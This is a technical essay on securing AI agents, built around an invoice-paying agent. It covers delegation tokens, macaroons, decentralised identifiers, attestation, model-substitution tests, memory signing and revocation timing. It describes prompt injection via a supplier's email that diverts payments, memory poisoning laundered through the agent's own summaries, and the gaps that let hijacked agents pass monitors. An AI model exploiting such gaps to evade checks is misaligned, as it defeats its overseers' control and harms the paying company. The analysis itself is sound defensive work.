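The company could avoid much of this machinery by giving the invoice agent its own right to pay and leaving the user out of the token. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) makes the classic argument against this. In Hardy's example, a compiler on a shared computer system had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records gave their file name as the destination for the compiler's debugging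 output, and the compiler overwrote them.

Every access check correctly determined whether the compiler was allowed to write to that directory, but none checked on whose behalf it was writing. An invoice agent with its own authority to make payments can be misused in the same way. The clerk can't approve a payment, but she can ask the agent to make it, and a payment service that checks only the agent's identity will allow it. If the token's subject is the clerk, the service has the information it needs to refuse.

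Recording the user in the subject field does much less against prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which text from a tool causes an agent to misuse the authority of the human at the top of the chain. If a supplier's email leads the manager's agent to pay the wrong account, the subject field still correctly identifies the manager, who has the right to pay. The field records whose authority the agent is using, but not that the email prompted the payment.

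Hardy's remedy was to combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability, which is a reference to the output file that also carries permission to write to it. The compiler would use that permission for the debugging output and its own permission for the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

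### Narrowing rights without a central server

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials that any holder can restrict further before passing them on, without contacting an authorization server. This suits an agent that starts a helper every few seconds, since token exchange needs a round trip to the server each time.

The method uses a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The payment service starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier for the credential, and computes a signature:

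*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Before giving the macaroon to the invoice agent, the service adds a restriction, or caveat, such as "at most 5,000 euros". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most 5,000 euros")

The agent receives the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. To authorise a helper for one supplier, it does the same again:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only supplier 4711")

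The helper presents the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. The payment service, which knows *K*, recomputes the chain, compares the result with *s*₂, and checks that the requested payment satisfies both caveats. The helper can add a third caveat in the same way. To remove the second, it would need *s*₁, which it can't derive from *s*₂. The helper can therefore only reduce its rights, and this guarantee comes from the mathematics rather than a server's configuration.

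Anyone who copies a basic macaroon can use it, so the program must keep it away from the model like any other credential. Verification requires *K*, so in practice each service checks the macaroons it issued itself. The chain shows which restrictions someone added but not who added them. To keep the manager visible, the payment service has to record her in the original identifier or a caveat. Someone also has to choose the restrictions. If the invoice agent's model chooses them after reading a malicious email, it may leave them out, although the helper still can't exceed the authority the agent had.

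### Decentralised identifiers

Everything so far assumes that someone runs an issuer that the others trust. This is easy inside one company, but harder when the invoice agent has to deal with an agent that a supplier started a minute ago on another platform. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents badly, because people can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another.

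Their alternative is the decentralised identifier (DID). An agent or its owner generates a key pair, derives an identifier from the public key, and publishes the identifier and public key in a shared record, typically a blockchain. Anyone can then look up the key without asking a central provider. Ramil and colleagues build on this with a four-layer framework called ABCD. The algorithmic layer records the model and configuration, the behavioural layer records measurements of what the agent does, the cryptographic layer holds the identifier and key, and the delegation layer links the agent to a responsible human for a limited time.

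Xu, Liu and colleagues built and measured a system of this type in *AgentDID* (2026). The agent's controller creates two key pairs, one for administration and one for daily use, so that a compromised agent can't rewrite its own identity record. Issuers then test the agent's claims about its model, tools and legal compliance and sign the ones they accept. When two agents meet, one sends a random number, and the other signs it together with the relevant credentials. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

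Each of 100 registrations on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain took about 15 seconds and would have cost 88 cents at average prices on the real network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain, and the full procedure with checks of the agent's current state took about 13.5 seconds. These times hardly changed as the number of simultaneous pairs rose from one to 50. The result is encouraging, but 50 pairs are far fewer than the millions of agents Xu and colleagues have in mind.

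The expense and delay look modest for an agent that lasts a year, but less so for one that lasts 12 minutes. If every instance of the invoice agent registered its own identifier, 3,600 runs in 30 days would cost nearly 3,200 dollars. A full check before each of its 240 calls would add 54 minutes to a 12-minute run. The company could check each partner once and remember the result, but it would again be trusting an agent based on an earlier check.

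Blockchains are also slow to revoke an agent's rights. In a worked example by Ramil and colleagues, a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks of 12 seconds each, or four minutes. The invoice agent could make 80 calls in that time. Ramil and colleagues propose holding any trade above 10,000 dollars for about 13 minutes, which is longer than the invoice agent's lifetime.

A deeper objection is that decentralisation removes less of the need for trust than it seems to. Nobody has to trust a provider for the identifier, but the identifier only links a name to a key. The useful claims about an agent, such as which model it runs, still come from issuers. Xu and colleagues assume that these issuers are honest and give each verifier a list of the ones to trust. Ramil and colleagues present their model hash as a way to avoid relying on third parties, yet their algorithmic layer includes an issuer's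 signature. They also keep the weights secret after deployment, so outsiders cannot recompute the hash to check whether it still matches.

Anyone can also create identifiers in bulk. Ramil and colleagues count on registration fees to deter this, but honest companies that start many short-lived agents must pay the same fees. Their delegation layer can establish who is liable for a loss, but they accept that it can't make that person pay more than any money locked up in advance.

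Carleton proposes a less radical way to establish trust between companies. The platform that hosts an agent signs a statement about it, and the agent exchanges this statement for an access token at the other company's authorization server. The two sides establish trust once, using the platform's published keys. This requires some agreement between them, but a company that is about to exchange invoices and money with a supplier usually has one. Decentralised identifiers make more sense for open markets where agents trade without any prior relationship, and Ramil and colleagues' main example is trading bots.

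### What a valid identity leaves open

Both decentralised systems try to add evidence about the agent's behaviour. Ramil and colleagues compare an agent's measurements with its declared profile. In their example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The response time then rises to 280 milliseconds, apparently because someone has swapped the model, and this sets off an alarm. They acknowledge that a swap adding only 30 milliseconds would pass. Their proof that the method detects tampering assumes that tampering pushes at least one monitored figure past its tolerance. The example also uses 30 days of observations, which no single instance of the invoice agent can supply.

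Xu and colleagues test an agent when it is contacted, using a readiness probe that requires it to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is online and can use its tools, but a hijacked agent can also pass. A second test compares a hash of the conversation so far with one computed from the verifier's copy. This detects an agent that has lost its memory of the exchange. It does not detect a supplier's malicious message within that exchange, because both copies contain the message and the hashes match.

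An injected email can therefore change what the invoice agent does next without changing its identifier, key, build, user or delegated rights. The identity and delegation fields in its tokens don't describe the agent's context.

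## Integrity and how it is measured

A company can know exactly which agent is making a request without knowing whether that agent is still in the condition it approved. Integrity is the name for that condition, and the literature on agents uses the word in three senses:

- Build integrity means that the agent is still running the approved build, including the approved model.
- State integrity means that nobody has corrupted what the agent has gathered during the run, which is its context and any memory it writes to and reads back.
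- Behavioural integrity means that the agent's actions stay within what the company approved.

One kind of integrity can fail while the others hold. If a reseller of model access substitutes a cheaper model without disclosing it, and that model handles the current invoices equally well, only build integrity has failed. If a supplier's email has put a false bank account into the invoice agent's context, but the agent hasn't yet paid anyone, only state integrity has failed. An agent with the approved build and no false information in its context may still pay the same invoice twice.

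### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is the established way to check a build from a distance. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out its general architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *RFC 9334*. The system being checked, called the attester, produces evidence, which is a set of signed claims about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make its own decision. In one of their examples, a bank system refuses to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state.

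Attestation can influence whether an agent gets a credential, but a service can also demand it at the moment of a request. Suppose the payment service does so. Beforehand, the company gives the verifier reference values, which are the hashes of the approved components, and the maker of the agent's hardware vouches for the key that will sign the evidence. The exchange could then run as follows:

1. The invoice agent asks to make a payment. The payment service, as relying party, replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
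2. A protected component on the agent's machine measures the agent's software, which means that it computes a hash of each part.
3. The component signs the measurements together with the nonce. This is the evidence.
4. The agent sends the evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the hardware maker's endorsement, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
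6. The verifier returns a signed result, such as "approved build".
7. The payment service applies its own rules to the result. It might accept payments of up to 5,000 euros from an approved build and none from any other.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record the evidence while the machine ran the approved build and present it again after replacing the program. An early IETF draft of the architecture also has examples that use timestamps for this purpose. Either method establishes only when the component signed the evidence. If the component measured the agent at startup and signs those measurements again on request, a signature made seconds ago may cover measurements that are ten minutes old.

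Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model. In their passport model, the agent gets a result from the verifier and shows it to each service it deals with. This saves the payment service a round trip to the verifier, but the service then relies on an older result.

The component that measures the agent must itself be sound, so attestation usually proceeds in layers. In an example by Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then measure an application such as the invoice agent's program. No layer produces the claims about itself, and none can alter them. If the approved program contains code that hashes the system prompt, the chain can extend to the prompt. No other layer measures the bottom one, however, so the verifier has to rely on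 the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

The invoice agent may run on a rented server whose administrator can alter any program in memory. The administrator could start the approved build, wait until the kernel has measured it, and then change it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed to prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines and the owner of the hardware cannot read or change what runs inside. The processor can also sign evidence about the code it has loaded there, so the company can check its agent on a machine it doesn't control.

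The company still has to trust several things:

- The chip must have no flaw that lets an attacker extract the signing key, and its maker must not vouch for false keys.
- The reference values must describe a build that someone has actually reviewed, because the hardware protects a faulty program as well as a sound one.
- The verifier must be honest and must apply a sensible policy.
- Everything outside the protected area needs separate evidence. If the program runs in a TEE but sends its context to a supplier's model, the evidence covers the program and not the model.

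### What a company can measure in an agent

A hash reveals any change to a file, down to a comma, so it works best on things that should not change at all. An agent has several such parts, though each measurement leaves something out:

| Component | What the company can record | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Program around the model | Hash of the code or of the whole software package | Faults in the approved code |
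| System prompt | Hash of the text, without variable parts such as the date | Whatever the program inserts into those parts |
| Tool definitions | Hash of the names, descriptions and parameters | Changes in the service behind the tool |
| Model on the company's own machines | Hash of the weights | Settings that affect its output, unless recorded separately |
| Model at a supplier | The name and version that the supplier reports | A substitution that the supplier doesn't report |

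Other parts of the agent change legitimately at every step. The context grows with each email and tool result, the agent may write notes for later use, and the number of payments made goes up. The company could hash these too, but a measurement is only useful in attestation if someone knows the correct value beforehand, and nobody can predict the hash of a context that contains this morning's emails.

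Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a check on the parts that should stay fixed. Their system covers agents that work for different organisations. Just before an agent's model runs, a monitor compares the running model with the approved one, the hash of the system prompt with the approved hash, and one tool, a web search, with the approved code. They attacked the agents with and without this check, running each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each. A panel of judge models decided whether the attack had been stopped:

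| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The figures above zero in the middle column mostly reflect models that refused to comply with the attack. A swapped model does the job without refusing, so only an outside check can find it.

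The three perfect scores were close to certain, because the experimenters changed a value and the monitor compared it with a stored copy. The simulation skipped the hard part of attestation, which is obtaining a true value from a machine that may report a false one. The monitor ran in the same process as the agents and had no evidence from hardware, and Nguyen and Husain accept that it offers no guarantee against someone who controls the host. The tool check compared the names of the module and function, so a changed function under an old name might pass. The check ran only once, where a request first entered the group of organisations, so agents that the request reached later went unchecked.

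Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the caller's host sends a signed report of the model, tools and prompt with each request, so that another organisation can check them. This is closer to real attestation, but a compromised host could still falsify the report, and the experimental results don't come from the package. The complete simulated system, which adds certificates and rules on tool calls, raised the share of attacks stopped from 40 to 80 percent across the 11 attacks measured in every configuration, but it made no difference for prompt injection.

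### Models behind an interface

A company that uses a model through a supplier's or reseller's interface must rely on the reported name and version, which can be false. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The auditors found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and 45.83 percent of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity.

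Guan proposes that the supplier, or another issuer the client trusts, sign each answer together with the request that produced it. The invoice agent's program adds a nonce to its request. The issuer rewrites the request in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and computes a hash:

*r* = SHA-256(label, standard form of the request and the nonce)

It computes a similar hash of the answer and signs both hashes. The agent's program recomputes them from what it sent and received. If a reseller has altered the prompt or the answer in transit, at least one hash won't match.

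Models often return an answer in pieces, so Guan chains the hashes. The starting value *c*₀ depends on *r*, and each piece then updates it:

*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(*c*ᵢ₋₁, hash of piece *i*)

A missing, extra or reordered piece changes the final value. Some intermediaries have good reason to change a request, for example to add a company's safety instructions. Under the scheme, they sign a receipt for each change, and the client decides which intermediaries to trust.

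AEX protects the path between the agent and whoever signs the answer. As Guan states, it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or rule out a hidden prompt added by the supplier. A supplier could swap in a cheaper model and still sign its answers. Guan has tested a prototype with a simulated gateway and provider on a local machine, so there is no evidence yet that suppliers would adopt it.

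Model Equality Testing needs no help from the supplier. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the matter as a statistical question: do the answers from the interface come from the same distribution as answers from a reference model? A single answer can't settle this, because a model's answers vary. The tester therefore sends the same set of prompts to both, collects several answers to each, and computes a distance between the two samples:

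distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the interface's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers to the same prompt depends on the number of positions at which they contain the same word or word fragment. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 17. Before any rescaling, the distance between the sources is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

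The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Some endpoints were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

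For the invoice agent, the test has several limits:

- It misses small changes. It had much less power when the only difference was a modest reduction in numerical precision. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters, it detected swaps between some Llama models only about three times in four.
- It needs a trustworthy reference. Meta publishes its weights, but for a closed model the company can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but not whether the supplier ever served the advertised model.
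- It describes a period rather than a run. The 250 answers it needs from the interface are more than the 240 tool calls that the agent makes in its whole life. The company would have to audit the service on a schedule, and a model upgrade in the sixth minute of a run could go unnoticed until the next audit.
- A supplier that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the right model and use another for everyone else.

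*DiFR* (2025) points out that such tests show only that the outputs are statistically consistent with a reference distribution. They can't confirm that the approved model produced one particular answer, such as the one that proposed a payment.

An agent's choice of tools also matters more than the wording of its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistic to that choice. The tester gives the model standard situations and records which option it picks in each. For the invoice agent, one situation could be that a supplier asks to change its bank details, and the agent can change the record, ask the clerk or do nothing. With enough samples, the test detects any difference in how often the model picks each option in the tested situations.

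### Two agents with identical measurements

Suppose the company now has everything described so far, and two copies of the invoice agent start from the same build, each in a TEE with the approved model. One copy reads only ordinary invoices. The other, in its fourth minute, reads an email with instructions to replace a supplier's bank details, and its model begins to follow them.

In the fifth minute, the verifier sends each agent a fresh nonce and requests evidence. The two agents have the same model version and the same hashes for the program, system prompt and tools. Both correctly pass the check because the attacker changed only the context.

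Better hardware wouldn't help. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a TEE faithfully executes an agent whose reasoning an attacker has hijacked, because the hardware guarantees that the code is unmodified but cannot evaluate the agent's purpose. AEX would confirm that the model received the malicious email and produced the answer that followed, which would help an investigator afterward but wouldn't stop the payment. Hashing the context would show that the two agents have read different things, but that is also true of any two healthy agents.

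*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) generalises the point. It divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, memory and tool execution, and presents a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The two invoice agents fit this description while the malicious instructions are still only in the context. But an attack on the context does harm mainly by leading to an action, which a control on actions may catch. So although the theorem is a good reason not to expect a build check to protect the context, it does not justify giving up on detecting injection elsewhere.

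### Signed and labelled memory

Since nobody has an approved value for an agent's state, the available defences record who wrote each item and where it came from. These defences are easiest to apply to the agent's memory, which is separate from its context and holds notes that it saves and later looks up. For example, the invoice agent might save a supplier's new bank details in its fourth minute and retrieve them in its ninth to make a payment.

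*SMSR* (2026) protects such notes with the keyed hash that macaroons also use. A signing service holds a secret key *K* and gives every legitimate entry a tag:

tag = HMAC(*K*, content, session, time)

When the agent searches its memory, the system recomputes the tags and leaves out any entry whose tag is wrong. An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have *K* has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag. This protects against outsiders who tamper with the store, but not against the agent itself. If the malicious email leads the invoice agent to save false bank details, the note gets a valid tag because it arrives through the legitimate route. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, has the same limit. It makes such an entry traceable but can't prevent a trusted agent from writing it after an injection.

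A signature needs to come with provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores with each entry which agent created it, through which protocol, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later modification. These facts identify the invoice agent as the writer, but the company also needs to know about the email. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller record that links an entry to the user's original request, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call that supplied the content, and the permission for the write. The record also labels untrusted data, and a program can check that label before the entry goes back into the context.

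Labels are easy to lose because the agent usually summarises an email in its notes instead of copying it word for word, and the summary looks like the agent's own work. According to *Ground Truth First* (2026), Louck has proved that defences based on an entry's content or lineage are unsound against this kind of laundering. An attacker can launder a claim through the agent's summary, a trusted tool that repeats it, or invented corroboration. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that unsafe influence can survive rewording, so a search for copied text won't find it.

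Louck's remedy is what the full title of *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls "origin-bound authority". As the name suggests, an entry's authority depends on its original source, and rewriting can't increase it. *Ground Truth First* reports that no attack succeeded against this design. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses a simpler rule with a similar aim:

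trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

Suppose the system rates unknown email senders at 0.2 and the content of a confident, well-written message from one of them at 0.9. The message gets the lower score, 0.2, because an attacker can easily write confidently. The information must keep that score through every summary the agent makes of it.

Some experimental evidence supports using provenance to clean up an agent's memory after it has been poisoned. *memorywire* reports a test of seven procedures for removing 30 malicious entries from an agent's memory while keeping the useful ones. The score combined the share of malicious entries removed, the share of useful ones kept and resistance to the malicious ones reappearing. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, whereas a tool that scanned for suspicious content scored 0.036. The scanner looked for typical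 injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the malicious entries were plausible false statements. Deletion by source even removed the laundered entries, presumably because the store still recorded their true origin. The test was small, with 30 malicious entries in one store, but the gap between the two scores is large.

The invoice agent can't reject everything from untrusted sources, because it has to get the amount and the invoice number from the supplier's email. A workable rule would let the email supply an amount but not a new bank account. Something outside the model has to enforce that rule, because the model may ignore a label in its context. Signed and labelled memory therefore solves only part of the problem. It can keep outsiders from altering the agent's notes and preserve the origin of a claim, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

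### Attesting behaviour

A third approach gathers evidence about what the agent does, rather than about its build or state. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for agents on computing clusters where researchers from many projects share machines and storage. It addresses the threat from an agent that has valid credentials but has read malicious instructions, perhaps in another user's data file.

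Each agent starts with a signed profile that specifies which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, which programs it may start, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's requests to open files, start programs and use the network. Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also issues random challenges so that nobody can hold reports back. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

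The roles are the same as in ordinary attestation, but the reference is a set of limits instead of an exact value. A profile can therefore stay the same while the context changes. It can also distinguish the two invoice agents once the hijacked one exceeds its limits, for example by sending the supplier list to an unknown address.

Li and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on one machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them, typically about half a second after the violation. It raised no alarms in a separate simulation of 42 harmless actions. In a further simulation, one of the four attacks got through when the researchers switched off an optional list of known injection patterns. This somewhat weakens their claim that the profiles are an alternative to such lists.

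In the tests, the agents typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes in the half second before AEGIS detected the attack. For three of the four attacks, that equals all the data the same attack sent in the simulation, so those thefts were apparently complete before they were detected. A larger theft would have taken longer, and AEGIS might have interrupted it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the profile, and a profile of this kind would have a serious gap for the invoice agent. The agent has to contact the payment service, so the profile must permit the connection. If the hijacked agent pays the attacker's account, the kernel monitor records an encrypted message to a permitted address but can't read the account number inside it. A check on the payment would need access to the proposed tool call before encryption, or would have to run inside the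 payment service. It would also have to run before the payment goes out, because a single call can transfer 5,000 euros and AEGIS intervenes only after a violation.

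## Continuous checking and withdrawal of access

Even AEGIS, which checks every second, can detect a theft too late. Products and standards often describe this kind of checking as continuous, but a computer checks at separate moments, and an agent can act between any two of them. How well the checks protect the company depends on three quantities:

- the interval between checks
- the age of the facts that each check uses, which engineers call their freshness
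- the delay before a decision takes effect

In the worst case, these delays add up. Suppose the payment service checks once a minute whether the invoice agent is on a list of blocked agents. The service refreshes its copy of the list every 30 seconds and takes 15 seconds to close a connection. If an administrator blocks the agent at the worst moment, the agent keeps its access for 30 + 60 + 15 = 105 seconds and makes 35 calls in that time. Checking every second would cut the total to 46 seconds. Checking even more often would save less than one more second, because refreshing the list and closing the connection would still take up to 45 seconds.

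### Time of check and time of use

A check can use fresh facts and still be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". For example, the invoice agent might read a supplier's bank details in one call and send the payment in the next, three seconds later. If another agent changes the details in between, the payment still uses the old ones.

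Ordinary software usually prevents changes between a check and the use that relies on it by making the two a single operation that nothing can interrupt. That is harder in an agent, because the model needs the result of one call before it can generate the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office tasks, such as banking and calendar work, that each needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 left room for a harmful change between calls.

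The researchers then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two tools into one, so that the second call follows without a pause for the model, worked much better, cutting the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the one environment where they tested it separately.

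Lilienthal and Hong also report that the three defences together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent probably includes only the runs the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of 55 plans is about eight, which is 12 percent of the 66 tasks. If so, the monitor missed most of the vulnerable runs, and the true reduction is unknown.

Fusing two calls prevents the model from seeing the first result before the second call. A fused tool can apply a test that a programmer can write down, such as whether the account number is unchanged, but it can't use the model's judgment of whether an email looks genuine. The record could also change in the short time between the tool's check and the payment. To catch such a change, the payment service has to compare the account numbers itself as it executes the payment. The agent would send the number it read earlier, and the service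 would refuse the payment if the record now contained a different one.

There is still little research on the problem in agents. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it. One is by Lilienthal and Hong. The other found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

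### Usage control

In traditional access control, a permission exists before anyone uses it and lasts until someone removes it. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a broader model, usage control, in which the system determines whether a right exists when someone tries to use it. The system can decide again during use and withdraw the right before the use ends.

The decision can depend on three kinds of requirement. Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and the resource, such as the agent's payment limit. Obligations are things the user must do. For example, the company might require the invoice agent to keep sending log entries while it is connected. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. The system can evaluate each kind before use, or "continuously or periodically" during use.

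Attributes can also change through use. Park and Sandhu give the example of prepaid credits, which the system deducts while a customer uses a service so that he can't overspend. The company could likewise give each run of the invoice agent a budget of 20,000 euros and subtract every payment. Once earlier payments have reduced the budget to 3,000 euros, the payment service refuses a payment of 4,000, even though it is below the limit of 5,000 per payment and nobody has revoked any of the agent's rights.

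Rechecking access during an action helps only if the action lasts long enough to interrupt. The company can stop a two-minute export of its supplier records partway through, but a payment is complete as soon as the service accepts it, so the company has to decide beforehand. For most of the invoice agent's actions, ongoing control therefore means making a new decision before each call.

Park and Sandhu wrote in 2004 that systems rarely implemented ongoing authorization, such as repeated checks for revocation. They also noted that the model needs a trusted and timely source for its attributes, but left that to whoever builds the system. The builder also has to decide what will trigger a new check of those attributes.

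### Four triggers for a new decision

The simplest trigger for a new check is the credential's expiry, because the company reassesses the agent at each renewal. Between renewals, the payment service accepts the credential regardless of what has happened. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, tokens there last an hour, so Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to respond to the deletion of a user's account.

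With polling, the payment service regularly queries the authorization server to check whether a token is still valid. The OAuth standards call this token introspection. Querying every 30 seconds would keep the result no more than 30 seconds old, but would require 24 queries per run, nearly all of which would return the same result as before.

Pushed signals avoid the wasted queries. The payment service subscribes to updates about the agents and users it deals with, and the identity system sends a message when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved final specifications for this in September 2025. Its Shared Signals Framework covers how messages are delivered, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the types of events they can contain.

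*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies eight types of event, including the end of a session, a changed credential, a device that no longer complies with policy, and a new risk level of low, medium or high. A message can give both the time of the event and the time the sender issued the message, so the recipient can tell how long ago the event happened. In one sample message, the two times are 168 seconds apart. This gap is only an example, but the invoice agent would make 56 calls in that time.

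The profile covers "human or robotic users", but none of the eight types is specific to a changed system prompt, a swapped model or a detected injection. A sender could report any of these as a higher risk level with a reason attached, provided both sides had agreed how the recipient should respond.

A recipient that gets no messages also cannot tell whether the connection has failed or there is nothing to report. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) therefore lets recipients request a test message. The profile's use cases cover only ended sessions and changed credentials, so two products that conform to it may still be unable to notify each other of a change in risk level.

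Kasselman and colleagues allow any party in an agent system to subscribe to such signals. A recipient notified of a revocation must stop using tokens and stored decisions that are no longer valid, and must enforce the change "without undue delay", with no time limit specified.

The most demanding trigger is the action itself. An enforcement point requests a decision before every call, which means 240 decisions in a run of the invoice agent. Every action is then checked, but the facts used in the check can still be old. If the decision point uses a list copied an hour ago, its decision will miss any changes made since, even if it arrives within milliseconds.

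| Trigger | How long a withdrawn right can remain usable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The rest of the credential's lifetime | The service can't react any earlier |
| Polling | The polling interval, plus the time to respond | Most queries bring no news |
| Pushed signal | The time to deliver and process the message | A lost message looks like no news |
| Check before every action | The age of the decision point's facts | Each action has to wait, and an outage affects all of them |

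A company can combine these triggers. Pushed signals are fast when they arrive, and a short expiry limits the harm when one gets lost.

### Revocation delays at Microsoft

Microsoft has used pushed signals for years in Entra, the service through which many companies manage their logins. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), it offered the feature as a preview in October 2020 and made it generally available in January 2022. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Entra lists the delays that customers should expect:

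| Change | Delay before services act on it |
|---|---|
| The user moves to a network address outside the permitted range | None |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions, or someone changes the password | Nearly none as a goal, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a user's group | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy changes |
| An administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 for the mail service |

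The differences depend largely on where each fact originates. A mail server receives the network address with every request, so it can apply a location rule immediately. Entra has to notify it when an account is disabled, and changes to groups have to be copied between systems before they take effect. Some uses also continue after a change. For example, a user who loses access while editing a document with others may be able to continue until she closes it.

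These delays are tolerable when an employee resigns, but 15 minutes is longer than the invoice agent's run. The usual delay may be much shorter than this upper limit, but a company relying on this process couldn't promise to stop any particular run before it finished.

The feature now covers some programs as well as people. According to Microsoft guidance summarised in Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a supported program can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail and files, within minutes if Entra rates it as high-risk or an administrator disables or deletes it. Otherwise, its token would last the usual 60 to 90 minutes. The program has to declare that it supports the feature, and other scope and licensing limits apply.

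Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. With pushed signals in place, it now issues tokens that last up to 28 hours in sessions that support those signals. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents the longer lifetime as a gain in availability, since users depend less often on the login service.

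Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is more doubtful about continuous access evaluation, because not every application supports the signals. There is even more reason for doubt with agents, because a token that lasts 28 hours would cover 140 consecutive runs of the invoice agent, which needs it for only one. If the message revoking the token got lost, a thief could use it until it expired.

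### What a short lifetime is worth

If the company gives the invoice agent an ordinary 60-minute token at the start of its run, the token stays valid for 48 minutes after the agent stops. In that time, anyone who has copied the token could make 960 more calls at the agent's rate of 20 per minute, and the company's list of running agents would show nothing unusual.

Now suppose each credential lasts five minutes and a thief copies one at a random moment during that time. On average, the thief has half that time left, which is 2.5 minutes or 50 calls. In the worst case, the thief copies the credential as soon as it is issued and has the full five minutes, or 100 calls.

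Revocation can shorten this. Let *L* be the credential's lifetime and *x* the time from the theft until revocation takes effect, with *x* no longer than *L*. The thief loses access at whichever comes first, expiry or revocation. The chance that the credential is still unexpired *t* minutes after the theft is 1 − *t*/*L*. Adding up this chance over every moment from zero to *x* gives the average time for which the thief can use it:

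mean exposure = *x* − *x*²/(2*L*)

With *L* = 5 and *x* = 1.25 minutes, this is 1.25 − 1.5625/10, or about 1.09 minutes. The thief can make about 22 calls instead of 50. The same formula shows how lifetime and revocation affect each other:

| | No revocation | Revocation after 15 minutes | Revocation after 1.25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credential | 600 calls | About 260 calls | 25 calls |
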